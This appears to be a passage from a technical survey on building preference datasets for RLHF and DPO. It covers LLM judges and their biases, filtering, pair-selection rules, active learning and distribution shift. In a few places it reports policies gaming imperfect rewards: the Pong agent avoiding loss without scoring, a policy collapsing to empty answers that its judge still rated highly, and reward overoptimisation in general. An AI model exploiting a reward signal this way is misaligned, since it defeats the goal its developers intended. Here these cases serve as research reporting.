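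The published template seems to always put the answer sampled at temperature 0.6 first. If GPT-4.1 mini tends to favour the first option, training on the data would partly teach a preference for low-temperature answers.

### How well judges match people

Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time. The students agreed with one another about 56% of the time, and chance agreement was about 33% because ties were allowed. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs. Judged by agreement, it was as good as one more annotator. It did less well on reasoning questions, where results based on an expert's answer key were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's.

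RewardBench 2 measures accuracy rather than agreement. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The results in the table are from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced both judges. The average also covers two categories that the table doesn't show.

| Evaluator | Average | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
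|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge model) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge model) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The small specialised reward model beat both general models on average, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than it in mathematics. All three did worst on precise instructions, which a program can often check with very little computation. The scores for factual accuracy call for some caution because Malik and colleagues labelled those responses by asking two language models and keeping the cases where they agreed, with only spot checks by people. If both models made the same error, it could count as the right answer.

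Reward models that score well on a benchmark can also give poor results in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested the newer benchmark by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of their picks. An evaluator does a similar task when it picks the chosen response from several samples, so the benchmark is a reasonable guide for labelling. They also ran 17 reinforcement learning runs, in which all the decent reward models did about equally well, except those that came from a different line of models than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Even top scorers often failed to improve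 the policy in those cases.

### Length, style and family resemblance

Evaluators often reward a response's appearance. The RM-Bench benchmark tests this by varying the length and formatting of correct and incorrect responses. Liu and colleagues report that one 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the correct response 80.0% of the time when the styles matched, but only 54.0% of the time when the incorrect one was more elaborate. An older 27-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% on those harder pairs, which is below chance. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B's accuracy fell less, from 95.0% to 86.5%.

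Judge models can also favour their own writing, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that this extends to models trained on it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against one another. For two large models $i$ and $j$, the leakage score is

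$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right),\qquad a_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2},\qquad a_j=\frac{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}{2}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

The table shows the average scores for GPT and Gemini models on two benchmarks.

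| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The effect isn't universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1%. It also doesn't depend on the judges recognising their students' answers, which they did no better than chance, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style probably accounts for a good part of the bias.

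Most of these figures come from student models that imitated whole answers. When Li and colleagues used the large models only to label preference pairs for DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. A label carries much less of a judge's style than a full response does. Even so, GPT-4 models both labeled UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval 2, so some of the gains reported with this combination could be leakage.

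### Swapping the order and adding judges

Judge models can also favour a response because of its position. Suppose 20 pairs out of 100 are too close for a judge to separate, and it picks the first response in each. If one model's responses always come first, that model wins all 20. Randomising the order, as Liu and colleagues did, splits those wins roughly evenly between the two models, which turns the bias into noise. Judging every pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but produces contradictory verdicts on those 20 pairs, which developers can then drop or treat as ties.

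Other biases are harder to remove. Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. With a prompt meant to counter the bias, it was 18.3. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, the best result of the five methods they tried.

Developers can also require several judges to agree. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3 8B scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each score. The researchers kept a response if its three scores were close together and were either all at least 7, which made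 it a good example, or all at most 4, which made it a bad one. For instance, they kept a response with scores of 9, 9 and 8 but discarded one with 6, 3 and 7. They kept 1,871 of the 54,236 responses.

The researchers trained Mistral on these responses with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers from 1 to 10, the model's score rose from 7.41 to 7.50. DPO on 10,000 ordinary pairs lowered it to 7.08, and training on 1,871 random responses lowered it to 7.10. GPT-4o preferred the new model in 50.4% of comparisons with a model trained on 10,000 pairs using SimPO, a relative of DPO, and preferred the SimPO model in 27.1%. But Mistral's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness judge penalised long derivations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 7.80. The method took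 13.8 GPU-hours, mostly to generate and judge the responses, compared with 2 for ordinary DPO.

The MT-Bench gain is small, and other results make it harder to trust. Removing the flaw-finding judge increased the number of examples by less than a tenth but lowered the score by 0.26 points, while switching to a Llama judge changed more than a quarter of the selected examples but lowered the score by only 0.05.

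### Errors that judges share

The case for model judges is strong on cost and consistency, and human annotators share biases too. But as with people, adding more judges only removes the errors that differ between them. If every judge's score has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error across $n$ judges is

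$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging three judges cuts the variance by two-thirds if their errors are independent, but by only a third if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can cut the variance by more than half. Three copies of Qwen3 8B with different instructions are likely to share many errors, and Yao and colleagues warn that consensus doesn't guarantee correctness.

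Shared errors are also hard to notice. If related models label the data, filter it and score the finished model, a flaw they share looks like success at every stage. The risk is greater when a model judges its own responses over several rounds. Human labels have errors too, but these are at least partly different, so human labels are useful for finding the errors that models share.

### Mixing people with models

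Liu and colleagues used people in this way to clean up 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran the following steps eight times.

1. People labelled a small "gold" set. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on a larger "silver" set, which judge models had labelled, and tested it on the gold set.
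3. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the software found up to eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. It also looked up a few for correct but uncertain predictions. If the reward model gave the right response a probability of 60%, it found four, and at 90% it found one.
4. Several judge models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their prompts as a guide. These labels joined the silver set, and people added more gold labels.

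The second stage needed no further human work. The best reward model from the first stage checked the labels of the remaining pairs, and judge models re-evaluated any pair where its prediction differed from the label. Another reward model, trained only on gold labels, filtered the pairs a second time. About 26 million pairs passed. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%, which suggests that many of those pairs' original labels were probably backwards.

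Tests on the first round of this process give the most direct evidence on whether judge models can replace people. Filtering new data with judge models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, and showing the judges similar gold examples added another 0.9. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. The judges were 2025 models, and stronger ones may have narrowed the gap.

The human advantage also depended on how people worked. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a guideline written for each prompt, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools as well. For developers with a limited budget, this favours collecting a few carefully researched human labels and using models to extend them to the rest of the data, rather than collecting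 many quick human choices.

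## Turning judgments into training pairs, and deciding which pairs to label

An evaluator that scores responses one at a time produces a list of numbers, but DPO and most reward models train on pairs. Suppose a judge model scores five responses to one prompt on a 10-point scale, giving A 8.5, B 8.1, C 7.9, D 5.0 and E 2.0. Five responses make ten possible pairs, and developers use several rules to decide which ones go into the dataset.

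| Rule | Pairs from this prompt | Average gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over E | 6.5 |
| Best against a random other | A over B, C, D or E, with equal chances | 2.75 |
| All pairs | 10 | 3.2 |
| All pairs at least 1 point apart | 7 (A, B and C each over D and E, and D over E) | 4.4 |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the most reliable label, but the contrast may be too easy. If E breaks off mid-sentence, the pair mostly teaches the model to finish its sentences. The rule also favours extreme scores, which are more likely to reflect a judge's mistakes, especially when there are many candidates. The highest of 30 scores is more likely to be inflated by an error than the highest of five.

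The usual version of UltraFeedback pairs the best response with a random other one. This adds closer comparisons, which can help a model learn finer distinctions. But in this example, it pairs A with B or C half the time, and the gaps between those responses may be just noise.

Using all ten pairs makes full use of the scores the developer has already paid for, but the pairs overlap heavily and some work against each other. C is chosen in two pairs and rejected in two others. When Lambert and colleagues built several pairs from each UltraFeedback prompt, the extra pairs hardly helped.

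A minimum gap removes the three doubtful pairs and keeps the rest. It also changes how much each prompt counts. A prompt whose five responses all score about 8 produces no pairs, while one with widely spread scores can produce ten. Developers can correct this by averaging the loss over the pairs from each prompt.

The gap between two scores matters because a judge is more likely to reverse a close pair. If the five scores are the true ones and the judge adds an independent error to each with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would put A and B in the wrong order 29% of the time, B and C 39% of the time, and C and D less than once in 10,000 tries. A dataset of all ten pairs would have almost one wrong label per prompt, and nearly all the wrong labels would come from the three closest pairs. Standard DPO can't allow for this because the record holds only "chosen" and "rejected", so A over B counts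 as much as A over E.

### Ties and near-ties

Judges that score in whole numbers produce many exact ties because they tend to give every good answer the same high score. Developers can drop tied pairs, pick a winner at random, or prefer the response the policy wrote, as Liquid AI did for LFM2. They can also try to get finer scores from the judge.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, took the last approach. Their judge, Qwen3 235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In place of the number that the judge wrote, they used the average of the five possible numbers, weighted by the probability $p_k$ that the judge gave to each:

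$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

If a judge assigns 70% probability to "5" and 30% to "4", the response scores 4.7. Another response with a 60/40 split scores 4.6, although the judge would write "5" for both.

On 60,829 UltraFeedback pairs, whole-number scores tied 14.7% of the time and agreed with the dataset's label 75.4% of the time. Weighted scores never tied and agreed 76.7% of the time. Removing the ties therefore added about 1 percentage point of agreement and 13 points of disagreement, which is a poor result, although Melikidze and colleagues count it as an improvement. Tossing a coin for each tie would have raised the whole-number scores' agreement to about 83%, and dropping the ties would have left pairs with 88% agreement. The weighted scores did do better on RewardBench 2, with 74.4% against 69.8% for the judge's single most probable number. But two responses whose scores differ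 only in the second decimal place are nearly tied, and a developer who doesn't need the pair is probably better off without it.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring brought the ties back. In 88.4% of the pairs, the judge then put all its probability on one number for every quality of both responses. Bai and colleagues had much the same problem with Constitutional AI.

### An audit of five public datasets

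Whichever rule developers use, the finished pairs usually include no record of how close the decision was. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025) therefore re-examines five public preference datasets: the Tülu 3 preference data, UltraFeedback, NVIDIA's HelpSteer, a general mixture called ORPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks.

Llama 3.3 70B labelled each prompt by type of task, difficulty and quality of writing. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the chosen and rejected responses. In four of the five datasets, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

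A mismatch doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Reward models make mistakes too, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another roughly 70% to 80% of the time. A second reward model gave similar results, but the two could share biases. The safer conclusion is that between a fifth and a third of these pairs are contestable, and a developer who trains on them is trusting whichever evaluator labelled them first.

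The audit also found more obvious faults. Many HelpSteer pairs have nearly identical scores, and the judge rated 35% of the dataset's prompts average or worse. In some of the code pairs, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just has more comments. The Tülu 3 data repeats a large part of UltraFeedback.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They kept a pair only if the prompt was well written and not very easy, the reward model agreed with the label, and the chosen response met a minimum score. They also removed duplicates, leaving 170,000 pairs. The table shows averages over 14 benchmarks for two models after DPO with the same settings.

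| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The first version barely beat the Tülu 3 data on Llama, lost to it on two of six other models, and did worse at coding and at following precise instructions. The filters had removed a disproportionate number of factual questions and reasoning tasks. The researchers added back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 factual and reasoning pairs with high-scoring answers but only average prompts. The resulting dataset is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and beat it on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

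Some of that margin probably comes from tuning, because the researchers adjusted the mixture after seeing its results on the same benchmarks. The first version's failure is the more useful finding, because it shows that filtering only for quality can unintentionally shift the balance of subjects. Deleting the hardest prompts from a pool carries the same risk.

### Small gaps or large ones

So far the evidence favours pairs with a clear gap. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) argue for keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps, and they report good results with a tenth of the data. But their gap is a different quantity, the expression $\Delta = \beta\log g_w - \beta\log g_l$ inside the DPO loss, calculated for a model already trained with DPO. It measures how far training has moved that model toward the chosen response $y_w$ and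 away from the rejected one $y_l$. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, among other things. That factor is 0.5 when the gap is 0, 0.12 when it is 2, and less than 0.01 when it is 5. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no effect on training.

Qi and colleagues computed the gap with an aligned version of Llama 3 8B and its SFT checkpoint, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Across four datasets, Tülu 3 8B trained on these pairs with DPO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 that was 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than when it was trained on a random 10%. Compared with training on the full data, the win rate was 2.4 and 1.1 points higher on two of the datasets and about the same on the other two. On one dataset, selecting the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, while training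 on all the pairs took 126.

The results for reward models were more mixed. The selected tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets but beat the full data on only one. With the Skywork preference dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the selected tenth, slightly below the 63.4% from random pairs. Keeping too few pairs also lowered accuracy. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, overall accuracy was 62.8% with 5% of the pairs, 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%.

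The advice to prefer small gaps is compatible with the advice to prefer large ones because they refer to different gaps. A large gap in a judge's scores indicates that the label is more trustworthy, while a small implicit gap indicates that the model still has more to learn from the pair.

| | Small implicit gap | Large implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gap in the judge's scores** | A clear lesson that the model hasn't learned | A clear lesson that it has |
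| **Small gap in the judge's scores** | A strong update from a doubtful label | Little effect, whether or not the label is right |

The best pairs are in the top left corner, but selecting by implicit gap alone also brings in pairs from the bottom left. Qi and colleagues rank gaps by their signed value, so a gap of −5 comes ahead of a gap of 0. A strongly negative gap means that the selecting model prefers the rejected response. Either the model is wrong, which makes the pair valuable, or the label is backwards, which makes it harmful. The update is large in both cases. Neither study tried the obvious remedy of removing contestable labels first, as in the UltraMix audit, and then choosing pairs with small implicit gaps from what remains.

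### Labelling one pair per prompt

All these rules need judgments on more responses, or more pairs, than the developer ends up using. Finding the best and worst of 30 responses means scoring all 30, which is tolerable with a reward model that needs little compute but impractical with human experts. Active learning is an attempt to predict which labels will be useful before collecting them. Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback to test this on preference pairs, working through the prompts in batches of 64.

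1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt in the batch. Each gets a random instruction to stress one quality, as in UltraFeedback.
2. A reward estimator predicts the quality of each response and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. The judge scores those two, and the higher score becomes the chosen response.
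5. The estimator trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The estimator consists of 20 small neural networks on top of a ready-made reward model, which stays fixed. Each network starts from different random values and gives its own score. Their average $\mu_j$ is the estimate for response $j$, and their standard deviation $s_j$ measures the uncertainty. Training holds each network close to its starting point early on. Otherwise the networks could all converge on the same answer, and their spread would no longer indicate what the system doesn't know. The estimate and its uncertainty give a plausible range for each response:

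$$L_j = \mu_j - k\,s_j, \qquad U_j = \mu_j + k\,s_j$$

where $k$ is 1 or 2. The researchers propose two selection rules, both designed to find large gaps in quality.

**Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** draws a random value from each response's range and picks the response with the highest value. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest value.

**DeltaUCB** deterministically picks the pair with the largest possible gap, $U_j - L_{j'}$, where $j$ is the candidate for the better response and $j'$ is the candidate for the worse one.

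Suppose the range is 7.5 to 8.5 for response A, 5 to 9 for B and 3 to 5 for E. DRTS compares A with E 75% of the time and B with E 25% of the time. DeltaUCB always compares B with E, because 9 − 3 is larger than 8.5 − 3. If B turns out to be mediocre, retraining lowers its range and makes similar responses look less promising.

Melikidze and colleagues compared these rules with seven others on the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They used each resulting dataset to train Tülu 3 8B with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model. The general benchmarks test school mathematics, following precise instructions and truthfulness, and also include AlpacaEval 2.

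| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average gap between chosen and rejected (1–5 scale) | Gain on four general benchmarks | The same without AlpacaEval 2 | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |
| Delta learning (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
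| Random pair | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |

The rules that produced wide gaps did far better in DPO than the others. Pairing the best response with the worst scored 7.5 points higher than pairing the best with a random other response, although the first rule also had 30 candidates to choose from instead of four. The chosen responses were nearly as good under both rules (4.9 and 4.7), so the rules differed mostly in the rejected ones (1.6 and 3.8). Delta learning did best overall in DPO but produced by far the weakest reward models. It also did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two training methods related to DPO.

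Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more pairs, about 40,000, to match one trained on the original UltraFeedback data. With prompts from three other collections, DPO training gained 8.8 to 10.7 points with DRTS pairs, compared with 3.3 to 5.2 with random pairs.

### Why finding the best response is the wrong goal

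InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from the study of dueling bandits, a standard problem in which a system can compare only two options at a time. Earlier work on active preference learning often borrowed such methods. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB aim to find the best option while wasting few comparisons on poor ones. Double Thompson sampling draws random values for the responses twice and picks the response with the highest value each time. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst case, then the response that could do best against it.

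Both methods selected high-scoring responses, as designed, with an average above 4.7 out of 5, the highest of any rule. But DPO learns little from comparing two excellent answers, so both methods did worse than picking pairs at random. InfoMax failed because it picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Small, erratic models are the hardest to predict, so they wrote a disproportionate share of the responses it selected. Even the preferred responses in its pairs averaged only 3.7.

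### What the savings depend on

The headline scores for the new rules somewhat overstate how well they perform. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than double the gain from random pairs. On RewardBench 2, the averages were 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as for random pairs. The researchers had chosen the estimator's settings by benchmark score, separately for DPO and for reward models, which may explain part of the drop.

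Active selection reduces labeling but not computation, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. This took about 600 GPU-hours for the UltraFeedback prompts. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30. The 15 largest models did much worse because their answers were too uniformly good.

A more serious limit is that the estimator's fixed part, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, had already trained on millions of preference pairs, so it could separate good answers from bad ones before the first batch. The researchers present expert fields and less common languages as natural uses for the system, but a good reward model is least likely to exist in those areas. They also used a judge model for all the labels, so nobody knows yet how well the saving carries over to human annotators.

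### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) reported that active selection gave almost no benefit in online DPO, where the current policy writes new candidates throughout training. The policies were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from an old, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to three sizes of GPT-5, with a safety model called Beaver and a Skywork reward model in between.

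Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then picks the response pairs for those prompts that have the largest implicit gap in either direction. They compared this with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels and training steps. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected pairs. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model.

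One cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random pairs (181 seconds versus 9).

Win rates alone were not reliable. In one run with Gemma and Beaver, the policy ended up giving only empty answers, yet Beaver still scored them above the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues therefore also tracked accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks. On the harmlessness prompts with the two weaker judges, Gemma lost an average of 10 to 12 points with random selection, because some runs collapsed, and almost nothing with active selection. The researchers suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models, but their other results don't consistently support this. On general instructions with the DeBERTa judge, Llama lost 9 points with active selection and gained slightly with random pairs.

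### How both results can hold

ActiveUltraFeedback chose among responses from 30 models of very different ability, so the choice of pair mattered a lot. The gap between the two responses was 1.0 in a random pair and 2.8 in a well-chosen one. In online DPO, the candidates all come from one model at one point in training, so they are much more alike and a selection rule can improve less on random choice.

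The rules also use different signals to choose pairs. DRTS and DeltaUCB use a quality estimate that comes from outside the policy and improves with every label, while the method that Oh and colleagues tested uses the policy's own implicit rewards. At the start of training, every implicit gap is zero, so that method has no basis for choosing pairs. Later, it picks the pairs that the policy already separates most sharply. Whenever the judge agrees with the policy, these pairs have a large positive $\Delta$. DPO learns least from such pairs, and Qi and colleagues would have discarded them.

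So the negative result is strong evidence against one method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and weaker evidence against active selection in general. Nobody has yet run DRTS or DeltaUCB on samples from a single policy. Labeling time also matters, because three extra minutes per cycle isn't worth spending when a reward model can label a pair in a fraction of a second, but would matter little if a specialist had to spend half an hour on each comparison.

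### Choosing prompts before generating responses

ActiveUltraFeedback and the online method both generate responses first and then choose among them. When a reward model does the labelling, generating responses often takes more compute than labelling them. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DOTA, a method that selects which prompts to generate responses for. Preference variance serves a similar purpose but requires several responses to every prompt.

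DOTA starts by generating pairs for a random 3% of the prompts. With these, it trains an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to place each prompt close to the pair that came from it. The aim is for prompts with similar embeddings to lead to similar pairs. It then sorts the whole pool into clusters (125 for one dataset) and estimates the value of each cluster from small samples. The measure is what the researchers call preference perplexity:

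$$\mathrm{PFP} = \log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

It is high when the policy finds the rejected response more probable than the chosen one, and it costs nothing extra because the policy computes both probabilities while writing the responses. To decide where to sample next, DOTA takes the cluster with the highest value of

$$\overline{\mathrm{PFP}}_j + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_i T_i}{T_j+1}}$$

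Here $T_j$ is the number of times it has sampled cluster $j$. The second term favours less-sampled clusters, and the weight $\alpha$ shrinks over time, so the search starts broad and then narrows. Sampling stops at 30% of the prompts, the policy trains on the resulting pairs, and the process repeats twice with the updated policy.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks with objective answers and total computation in units of 10¹⁸ operations. Less-is-More is an earlier method that generates pairs for every prompt and keeps the 30% with the largest reward gaps, as measured by both a reward model and the policy's implicit rewards.

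| Data used in each iteration | Llama 3 8B: score | Computation | Qwen3 4B: score | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of prompts | 39.3 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 3.3 |
| Less-is-More | 41.6 | 11.3 | 51.5 | 6.8 |
| DOTA | 42.8 | 6.0 | 52.6 | 3.4 |
| All prompts | 42.4 | 19.8 | 52.9 | 11.0 |

DOTA matched training on all the prompts with about a third of the computation, barely more than random selection used. Its candidates came from the policy itself, as in the study by Oh and colleagues, so similarity between candidates can't be the only reason active selection failed in that study. The choice of measure seems to matter at least as much. Zhang and colleagues also criticize Less-is-More for its choice of measure, since a pair can have a wide score gap and still be useless if the policy has already learned the difference.

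DOTA's theoretical argument for preference perplexity is weaker than its results. The argument shows that when the policy stays close to the reference policy, the DPO update depends mainly on the slope of the log-probability difference. DOTA then uses the size of that difference as a proxy for its slope, but a large difference can have a gentle slope. The measure also depends heavily on length, because every extra token makes a response less probable. If both responses have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 give a value of 100, however well the policy already ranks them. DOTA may therefore favor prompts for which the reward model prefers long answers.

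The quality of the clusters depends on the first 3% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues warn that unusual prompts may end up in the wrong cluster, so a developer who needs rare cases, such as certain safety problems, would do better to set those prompts aside and generate responses to all of them.

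## Why a dataset collected once stops fitting the model

Each label in a preference dataset records a judgment about particular responses, usually written by an earlier model. Training on the labels changes what the model writes, so its new responses may be unlike any the evaluator judged. A reward model will still score them, but those scores are partly guesses. This problem, called distribution shift, is the main reason developers collect data in rounds. Lambert lists the need for labels on the model's own responses as one of two main challenges with preference data, alongside the cost and difficulty of collecting it.

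### How a rare habit becomes a common one

Suppose a model ends 1% of its answers with a summary, and a developer collects labels on 1,000 pairs of its responses. About 20 of the 2,000 responses end with one, and nearly all of those are paired with a response that doesn't.

1. The evaluator prefers the response with the summary in 13 of the 20 pairs. Even if nobody cared about summaries, they would win at least 13 times out of 20 about 13% of the time.
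2. The reward model fits these choices by giving summaries a bonus of $\log(13/7) \approx 0.62$ points.
3. The developer trains the policy with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. Under the exact solution to the training objective, the bonus multiplies the odds of a summary by $e^{6.2}$, or about 490. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 5 to 1, so 83% of answers now end with a summary.
4. The old model mostly summarised long answers, where a summary is useful. The new model also summarises answers of two lines. The dataset has no such cases, so the reward model gives them the same bonus.

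The average score rises by half a point, and the developer can't tell from the old data that the answers have become worse. If the developer labels 1,000 pairs from the new model, about 280 of them will have a summary in one response but not the other. That is 14 times as much evidence, and some of it comes from short answers.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same weakness. Its loss covers only the responses in the preference pairs, so the probabilities of all other responses depend on how the model generalises.

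Researchers had already met this problem in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's recorded actions. Recordings of good drivers don't show a car how to recover from drifting out of its lane. DAgger, a method Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, addresses this by letting the learner drive and having the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches.

### Early evidence from games and summaries

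In one of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The labels came from the game's real score, so human error didn't cause this failure. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, probably because the system rarely scored in its early games.

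Ziegler and colleagues made a similar comparison with text. In the online version, they kept collecting labels on the current policy's writing and retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, all the labels came from the original model's writing. With 5,000 labels, the two versions were about equally good at making text more cheerful or more descriptive. With 60,000 labels on summaries, people preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.)

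Luck may explain some of this gap, because results varied a lot between training runs. On the Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 in 60% of comparisons. Online collection also made the software hard to debug and the labellers' work hard to check, which is partly why the researchers failed to notice that labellers were rewarding copied sentences. They planned to collect labels in batches from then on, with a full training run between batches.

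### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers need to know the true quality of a great many responses to see exactly when training starts to do harm, and human judgments are too expensive at that scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

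They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

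$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each experiment, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly overoptimisation erodes that gain. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score peaks at 0.83 when the software picks the best of about 43 responses, and the gain falls to zero when it picks the best of about 180,000.

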